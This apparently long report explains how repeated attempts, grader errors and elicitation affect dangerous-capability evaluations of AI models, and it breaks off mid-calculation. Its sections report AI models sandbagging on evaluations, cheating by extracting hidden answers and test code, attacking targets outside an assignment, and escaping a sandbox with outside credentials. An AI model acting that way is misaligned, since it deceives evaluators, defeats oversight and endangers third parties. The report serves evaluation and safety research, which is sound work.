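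Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer must show before treating failed elicitation as a limit on risk. The developer can argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Otherwise, the developer must show that the model would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that the training would stop it from sandbagging on both those tasks and the test.

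A developer could argue that sandbagging is unlikely by pointing out that a model's scores fit the trend of earlier models and contain no strange gaps. Redwood Research notes that such gaps are easier to notice if a model withholds on only a few tasks, but that ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour if it withholds on many. The results of AISI's contest are consistent with this trade-off, though it had only one model of each kind. The auditors suspected Oak, which withheld narrowly, before they could train it. They didn't notice that Cedar was withholding broadly, but training it on most of the other tasks restored much of its performance.

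Redwood Research also thought that the models of its time could barely reason about deceiving an evaluator. Jang and colleagues' results weaken that argument as applied to later models.

Developers also can't easily show that a model that sandbags on the test would sandbag on the training tasks too. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the behaviour never appears during training. A model might also recognise that someone else wrote the training examples, imitate them well during training, and still withhold capabilities in its own text. Wang and colleagues' finding that models can sometimes recognise inserted text makes this more plausible. A developer could guard against it by mixing human-written passages irregularly into the model's own answers, so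 that the model can't predict whether it will have to continue a human's text or its own.

Training on examples should stop a model from withholding capabilities, because "do not hold back" is a simple change that the model may need very few examples to learn. The single-example results in AISI's contest and the quick recoveries in Jang and colleagues' experiments support this.

Redwood Research worries most that human examples may be worse than what the model could do with its own methods. In one test of research skills, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work like a human could therefore lower its performance and lead the evaluator to underestimate the risk. Reinforcement learning lets the model keep its own methods, but exploration hacking can defeat this training. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies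 for the model and check that it carries them out competently.

Training can also lead an evaluator to overestimate the risk if it teaches the model a skill that users couldn't teach it themselves. The auditors in AISI's contest trained an honest model in the same way for comparison, and it gained ten points on general reasoning, so a gain of that size needn't mean that a model was withholding ability. Models respond differently to the same training, so an evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting ten points from every other model's gain.

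Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task without first trying to prove that the models are sandbagging. This training can recover performance whether the model was withholding it or the test conditions were a poor fit for the model. The researchers still want better detection methods, because developers also need to know if a model is deliberately deceiving its evaluators.

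Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model they know is withholding capabilities, as in AISI's contest and Jang and colleagues' experiments. But a model designed to underperform may reveal its abilities more easily than one that developed the behaviour by itself. To know whether the method has recovered the full skill, researchers also need to have measured that skill already, for instance by unlocking it with a password. They have no such measurement for an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

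## How do guessing, faulty grading and selection distort results from many attempts?

A model with no relevant ability can look capable if it gets enough attempts. If it guesses at random on a question with four options, its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is about 94% (1 − 0.75^10).

A model with some relevant knowledge that answers correctly 40% of the time has a pass@10 of 99.4%, only five points above the guesser's. The single-run success rate separates them much better. In 100 runs, the first model would get about 40 right and the guesser about 25, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

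*INFUSER* (2026), a study of training methods, leaves pure multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k results for this reason. Open-ended answers can sometimes be guessed too. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every one at least once. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random on each attempt would have a 97% chance of solving a given problem within 100 attempts.

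Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and that the weight shifts towards values of τ near zero as k grows. At k = 100, 63% of the weight lies on values of τ below 1%. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the original model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. The best of the trained versions reached 34% and 23%.

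A reliability threshold can also make a dangerous model look safe. A model that completes a network attack in 5% of runs gets no credit at a threshold of 20%, although an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed. The threshold should therefore be only slightly above what guessing could achieve. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer. That is sensible for ranking models, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation k should match the number of attempts an attacker could make. Evaluators should instead change the task until guessing no longer works.

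### When the grader accepts failures

Suppose a model can never do a task, but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of failures. After 100 attempts, the chance that the grader has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With the same grader, assuming that it accepts every real success and that its errors are independent, the results for other models are:

| True success rate | Apparent pass@100 | True pass@100 | Accepted attempts that are correct |
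|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 87% | 63% | 50% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% |

False acceptances matter most when success is rare, which is also when evaluators most need many attempts. Evaluators can test a grader on known failures, but it would have to reject about 5,800 of them without a mistake to show that false acceptances add less than 5 percentage points to pass@100. Reading the accepted attempts is usually easier, because a 1% error rate produces only about ten false successes in 1,000 runs.

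Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when people search for a correct answer using a grader that sometimes accepts wrong ones. They had language models write programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and graded the programs with its standard tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. In one problem, the model had to return the positive numbers in a list. Its program was incorrect because it also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

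On a given problem, more attempts don't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so they can't lift accuracy above a ceiling. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they had. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues examined four models on the assumption that acting on a wrong program does four times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and accepted programs for the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong. In general, if a mistake does C times as much harm as a success does good, acting on an accepted answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds C ÷ (C + 1). For C = 4 that is 80%,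 well above the 50% in the third row of the table.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Let p be the success rate, t the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The chance that the grader accepts an attempt is then

s = t × p + f × (1 − p).

If the user picks at random among the accepted attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

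(t × p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the first factor is the upper limit on the product.

Iyengar also reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader's error rate on an older model holds for a new one. The higher error rate for GPT-4o is compatible with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes for the tests to miss. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at these error rates 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

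Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A single judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53%. On graduate-level science questions, however, nine calls raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

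False acceptances also undermine methods that use earlier results to decide how to allocate further attempts. In *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), one such method raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27% with a reliable grader. The gain remained when the grader wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it wrongly accepted 5% of failures. Another attempt can make up for a wrongly rejected answer, but the search stops once a failure is accepted.

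### When the model cheats

A model may also find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

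The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success gives credit for exploiting a flaw that real work may not contain. Leaving out cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

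Repeated attempts give a model more chances to exploit faulty grading. If a model finds a shortcut in 2% of runs, it has an 87% chance of finding one at least once in 100 independent runs. An evaluator should therefore read the successful runs and report legitimate successes and cheats separately. In a hacking evaluation, a model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the assigned task but has still shown some skill at hacking.

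### When passing the tests is not enough

Even a solution that passes its tests legitimately may fall short of what users need. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source software projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

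Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the finding is weak evidence about solutions that pass. All four were rejected, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%. In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four of the projects' maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, after an adjustment for their accepting only 68% of human solutions that had been merged. The models' scores were about 24 points lower under this review than under the automated tests.

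METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Many of the faults would matter little to an attacker. All four of the test-passing solutions in the 2025 study lacked adequate tests of their own, but only one had a fault in its main function. Poor documentation doesn't stop a malicious program from working, so an evaluator who judged it by a maintainer's standard would understate the danger. The definition of success should therefore depend on what the likely user needs.

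### When correct work fails

Graders can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks that OpenAI had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, software engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks have serious faults and has withdrawn its recommendation.

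In one task, the instructions showed lines of text that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails every time. If an evaluator ran the task 300 times and saw only failures, the usual calculation would put the model's success rate below 1%, even if all 300 answers were right.

In the audit, the engineers also judged that 9.4% of the tasks had the opposite fault, tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks.

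Error rates differ between benchmarks. METR's follow-up used an older set that people had already screened for unfair tests. When maintainers reviewed solutions that the tests had rejected, they found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues. To check a grader, an expert can solve the task from the same instructions that the model receives. If the expert's correct solution fails, the grader is at fault. It isn't enough to check that the original developer's solution passes, because developers often write the tests to fit that solution.

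### Choosing the best result

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, runs each 20 times and reports only the highest success rate. If every prompt has a true success rate of 10%, the reported rate will be about 24% on average, because the evaluator has picked the luckiest of 20 samples. Choosing the best seed, temperature or saved version of a model inflates results in the same way. Reporting only the best of the ten identical rounds that Bjarnason and colleagues ran would have overstated one agent's average score by 2.5 points.

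Evaluators can correct for this by running the winning prompt again and reporting only the new runs. If the prompt won by luck, its rate will fall back to around 10%, but if it really is better, it will keep most of its advantage. New runs on the same tasks aren't enough to draw conclusions about other tasks, because a prompt can suit the particular tasks used to choose it. Iyengar chose the settings for his method on a random half of the tasks and measured their performance on the other half.

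Selection inflates the success rate, but it doesn't invalidate a confirmed success. The evaluator should report how many prompts and runs the search took, since an attacker may have to do a similar search.

### Help inside a prepared state

When an evaluator starts a model partway through a task, the starting state can give it unintended help. For example, a model attacking a network might have to find the one service out of eight that has a flaw. If the evaluator starts the model inside that service and it succeeds in 40% of runs, that rate doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the service. A model that picked a service at random and couldn't try another would succeed in 5% of full runs.

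Starting the model from a prepared state can also give it help, which adds to the errors from multiplying success rates across milestones. The files may list only the relevant machines, or the notes may leave out the false leads that a real search would have turned up. Even from a tidy record of progress, the model can infer that it is on the right path. An evaluator can measure the effect by removing one piece of help at a time, or by comparing the help with an equally long but useless note, as Shao and colleagues did with their hint. The report should then list whatever help remains, so that readers can judge whether a real user could supply it.

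### Would a real user benefit from the one success?

Pass@k credits a model if any attempt succeeds, but a real user has to find that attempt among the failures. Iyengar therefore treats the chance of success as the chance that the attempts include a correct answer, multiplied by the chance that the user picks it if they do. A small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but choosing the most common answer to each problem got only about 43% right. If only one of 100 plans for a laboratory experiment works, someone choosing at random has a 1% chance of picking it, and testing each plan might take weeks.

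However, success at some tasks is obvious without a grader. An attacker who has gained access to a computer, for example, can see its files. Stroebl and colleagues make a similar exception for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, because the checker never accepts a wrong one. For tasks like these, pass@k is a fair measure of what a patient user could achieve, provided they can afford the failed attempts and aren't harmed by them.

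Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a way to include the price. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, divides the total cost of all runs by the number of successes to get the expected cost per success. Two of its results for one leading model were:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
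| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The first challenge is much cheaper to solve, even though its lower success rate makes it look harder. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved at these prices.

The expected cost is an average, so an attacker can't rely on it. With $224, they could pay for about 59 runs of the first challenge and would have a 64% chance of success. A 95% chance would take about $670. The estimate can also be very imprecise when it is based on few successes. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the true expected cost could be anywhere from about $40 to $9,000.

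For unsolved tasks, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, including the cost of any help. Under the bound for zero successes, which is about 3/n after n failures, the expected cost per success is roughly at least a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests a minimum of about $3,300 per success, while spending $2 suggests a minimum of less than $1. Irregular notes that prices fall over time and that attackers may have cheaper methods than the evaluator, so reports should also give the number of tokens.

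Cost per success is a poor guide when a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Let d be the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for instance because the target fixes the flaw. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p) × d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

For a success rate of 5%, this gives:

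| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

An attacker who scans thousands of poorly guarded systems is near the top of this table, while a state agency that wants to enter one closely watched network undetected is near the bottom. For the agency, pass@1 is a much better measure than pass@100.

Some users need every attempt to work. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate for one task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), which the evaluator averages over the tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

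A high pass^k is a warning sign for attacks that allow no mistakes, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe. Grader errors also affect pass^k in the opposite direction from pass@k. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, a perfect model has a pass^10 of about 60%.

Current models' results can still vary a good deal between attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts per task. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right at least once on 54% of tasks but all three times on only 31%. In another group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three.

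## How do developers and institutes use repeated attempts in dangerous-capability evaluations?

Developers publish the results of their dangerous-capability tests mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Even within one company, the number of attempts and the method of combining them into a score vary from test to test.

The table below gives examples from cybersecurity. *Section 3* and *Firefox 147* are from an online summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The other figures come from AI World, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

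| Test and model | What the score counts | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6 | pass@30 | about 100% | AI World |
| Cybench, Claude Mythos Preview | pass@1 | 100% | *Section 3* |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | Tasks solved on the first attempt | 88.0% | noze |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | Tasks solved within four attempts | 99.2% | noze |
| Firefox 147, Claude Mythos Preview | Share of 250 trials that fully succeed | 72.4% | *Firefox 147* |
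| Known software bugs, Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found in at least one of three runs | 11 of 21 | Help Net Security |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 have the same score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. But Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten trials at each of 35 challenges, while Opus 4.6 needed only one success in thirty trials to pass a challenge (pass@30). A model with a 15% success rate on every challenge would score more than 99% at pass@30.

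SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of its failures must therefore come from tasks it fails nearly every time, which cannot be inferred from either figure alone.

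In the test on known bugs, Anthropic gave the model old versions of four software projects and counted a bug as found if any of three runs triggered it. A bug that the model finds in 20% of runs would count as found about half the time. Each run could also include up to 1,000 trial inputs, which the researchers scored after the run ended, so a single run could contain many guesses.

Anthropic also checked whether the models might remember the bugs by asking about all 21 without providing the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised, and ten of the other twelve. Some of that gap may come from memory. More runs can't correct for this, because a model that remembers a bug can find it repeatedly and appear reliably skilled.

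### Rare successes, best results and budgets

The Firefox test asks a model to turn a known flaw in the browser into a working attack. Anthropic ran it five times for each of 50 kinds of crash. Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in two of the 250 trials (0.8%). Anthropic counted 181 successes for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had tested each kind of crash only once, it would have had about a 60% chance of missing both of Opus 4.6's successes and reporting a rate of zero.

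The definition of success matters at least as much here. Counting partial successes raises Opus 4.6's rate from 0.8% to 15.2% and Mythos Preview's from 72.4% to 84.0%. The setup also lacked the browser's process sandbox, which a real attacker would have to defeat.

Other results are the best of several attempts. According to *Section 2*, another part of the same summary, Anthropic reported the best speed-up for one AI research task and the average speed-up for another. The best speed-ups on the first task were 399-fold for Mythos Preview, 190-fold for Opus 4.6, and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5. These maximums are a poor basis for ranking the models unless each had the same number of trials. Even then, luck may explain why the older Opus beat the newer one. For ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws, Anthropic reports both the highest level a model reached in three trials and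 the average over all trials.

Readers also need the sampling settings and the token budget. For the Mythos Preview cyber tests, *Section 3* lists the default temperature, top-p and effort. The model's built-in thinking was switched off, and it had a separate tool for reasoning. Results at these settings show what an ordinary user would get, but an attacker who can change the settings may get more from the model.

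Token budgets are easy to misreport. In June 2026, a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 changed the stated budget for one evaluation from 1 million tokens to unlimited. This changes what a failure shows, because a model that fails with 1 million tokens might succeed with 10 million, whereas a failure with no limit can't be attributed to the budget.

Outside testers also mix measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for two sets of challenges, but for a third it gives the number solved at least once, 20 out of 22. On the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software with no planted flaws, the average success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. If Astra failed every attempt at more than half of the hard challenges, and each challenge counts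 equally, it must have succeeded more than 78% of the time on the rest, so 39% would not describe its chance on a typical hard challenge.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had a rediscovery rate of 89.6% on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 got 81.3% with its safeguards off. On ExploitGym, another test of attack writing, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, notes that not all of those tasks are solvable, so 39% understates the share of solvable tasks it completed.

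Tests that need people are much harder to repeat. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, experts worked with the model on one of two scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Repeating an exercise like that a hundred times would take too much expert time. The participants were also estimating what would have happened without the model, so a comparison group working without it would provide stronger evidence.

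Some model cards give outsiders little information. thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer card did the same in several places. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's card for that model thin compared with Anthropic's. These are one critic's judgements of older cards, but the complaint about missing results matters for repeated testing because outsiders cannot calculate an uncertainty range for a result that the company has not published.

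### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has run its 32-step network attack on several models since Mythos Preview first finished it in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's figures from May were 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two OpenAI models that broke into it. AISI published the results in December 2026.

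The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. It excludes rates so low that this many successes or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that this many or fewer would be equally rare.

| Network and model | Successful runs | Success rates not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 (first figure) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
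| 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 32-step attack, newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Ten attempts were enough to show that Mythos Preview could do the attack, but too few to measure its success rate precisely. An attacker making ten attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success if the true rate were 7%, and would be almost certain of one if it were 65%.

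The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed the "Cooling Tower" attack, which the earlier one had failed, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

The contrast is much clearer on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between that and 12 successes out of 12.

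AISI left out a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra that an infrastructure problem cut short. Counting it as a failure would have made the observed success rate 92%. Leaving it out seems right because the problem had nothing to do with the model. An evaluator who also drops runs in which the model gets stuck or crashes its own tools will overstate the success rate.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The five hours in the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* is the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, and that run cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect, and at the median cost, 12 runs would still total only about $2,000.

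Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team responded to what the machines' automated protection detected. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks better agent software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

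AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities, which is fair for an attacker who starts from the same position and faces the same defences. But twelve successes from an unintended position inside the network don't set a minimum for an attack from outside, where the model would first have to reach that position. AISI plans to test the next version from both positions, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

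### Rates of unrequested behaviour

AISI has also published rates for actions it didn't ask a model to take. In September 2026, it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks took place in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Reporting only whether each model had ever done this would have put the two in the same category.

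A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it. For example, these two figures could come from 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol, in which case the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

Anthropic tested a related behaviour across many situations. It put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

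| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 scenarios, each of the two lowest figures has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test can't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.2. Both rates are clearly far below Mythos 5's. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. If that suspicion made it more careful, its rate in ordinary use could be higher, and running more scenarios wouldn't reveal this.

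### Which failures should count?

Before treating a failure as evidence that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator has to decide how much help the model should have had. AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for experiments on that help. Researchers who follow it set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the material they use to develop a technique. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI's summary of the protocol doesn't specify a number of runs, and it describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

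METR's guidelines from 2024 are more specific about individual failures. The evaluator first improves the agent on a set of development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

- A spurious bottleneck is easy to fix and says little about ability. The model refuses, for instance, or a bug cuts off the instructions, or the agent submits an answer without checking it although it has plenty of budget left.
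- A real bottleneck has no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of information from earlier in the run.
- A tradeoff has a fix that would help on this task but might hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, while one that checks less will make more mistakes.

The evaluator should fix every spurious bottleneck, even during the final test. METR asks evaluators to make a serious attempt to fix real bottlenecks on the development tasks, but any failures these bottlenecks still cause in the final test count. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real bottlenecks.

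Repeated runs help evaluators distinguish spurious failures from real ones, which they couldn't do from a single run. METR expects a spurious failure to appear several times and mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. A model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need has a real problem with judgement.

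METR's rule for spurious failures allows quite different scores. Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten runs, refuses in three and makes real mistakes in five. The evaluator may fix the refusals and run the task again, patch a run and let it continue, or count it as a success. Counting the refusals as successes gives a success rate of 50%. But the model succeeded in only two of the seven runs where it tried, so repeating the three refusals would probably add about one success, for a rate of about 29%. The 50% figure is useful as a deliberately cautious limit, but it should not be read as a measured success rate.

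METR also treats very uneven results as a possible sign of a problem with the task. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the task may have an ambiguous instruction, a tool that sometimes crashes or an answer the agent can guess. The scores may also reflect real variation in the agent's performance, since identical runs can differ a lot, so the evaluator has to read the runs before deciding.

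In its guidelines, METR treats a significantly lower result after removing or repeating runs as evidence of gaming, to guard against an evaluator who wants a low score. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with a known, password-locked ability. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

### What laws and company frameworks require

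The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. Under the code's safety and security chapter, elicitation should be state-of-the-art and at least match what realistic misusers could do, but the chapter doesn't specify a number of runs. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them.

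A law of this kind depends on how precise the frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 39%. Companies often reserved the right to act "as appropriate". If a company commits only to appropriate testing, a regulator would have trouble showing that it violated its framework by doing only three runs.

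The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the biology threshold is whether the model can help to synthesise novel weapons. Anthropic decided that it can't, partly because of weaknesses it had also seen in Mythos 5.1. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's same decision for Mythos 5.2, but asks what result would have changed it. A success rate from a hundred runs can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold unless someone has decided beforehand which rate would be too high.

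These judgements can affect who gets access to a model's capabilities. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

Developers who set a numerical threshold still need a rule for handling uncertain estimates. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the speed of its own research progress. METR estimated a factor of 1.88 for an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the company was below the threshold, but thezvi argued that nobody could say so with confidence. Soon after the release, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

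The disagreement is about the burden of proof. With an estimate of 1.88, a developer need not act if the rule is to act once the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, but must act if the rule is to do so unless the evidence rules this out. The network attack raises the same problem. If a framework set its threshold at a 50% success rate, three successes in ten attempts would fall below it but would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 65%.

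## How many attempts does an evaluation need, and how should it spend them?

The number of runs an evaluation needs depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make and what total chance of success would be unacceptable. Suppose a criminal group wants to take over a company's network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so about $17,000 would pay for 100 attempts. Suppose also that the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that the group succeeds in those 100 attempts.

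The 1% limit is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. The developer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each group separately or to all of them combined. If 50 such groups each have a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 39% chance that at least one does.

### From a campaign to a number of runs

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 1% gives

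p = 1 − 0.99^(1/100) = 0.0001005,

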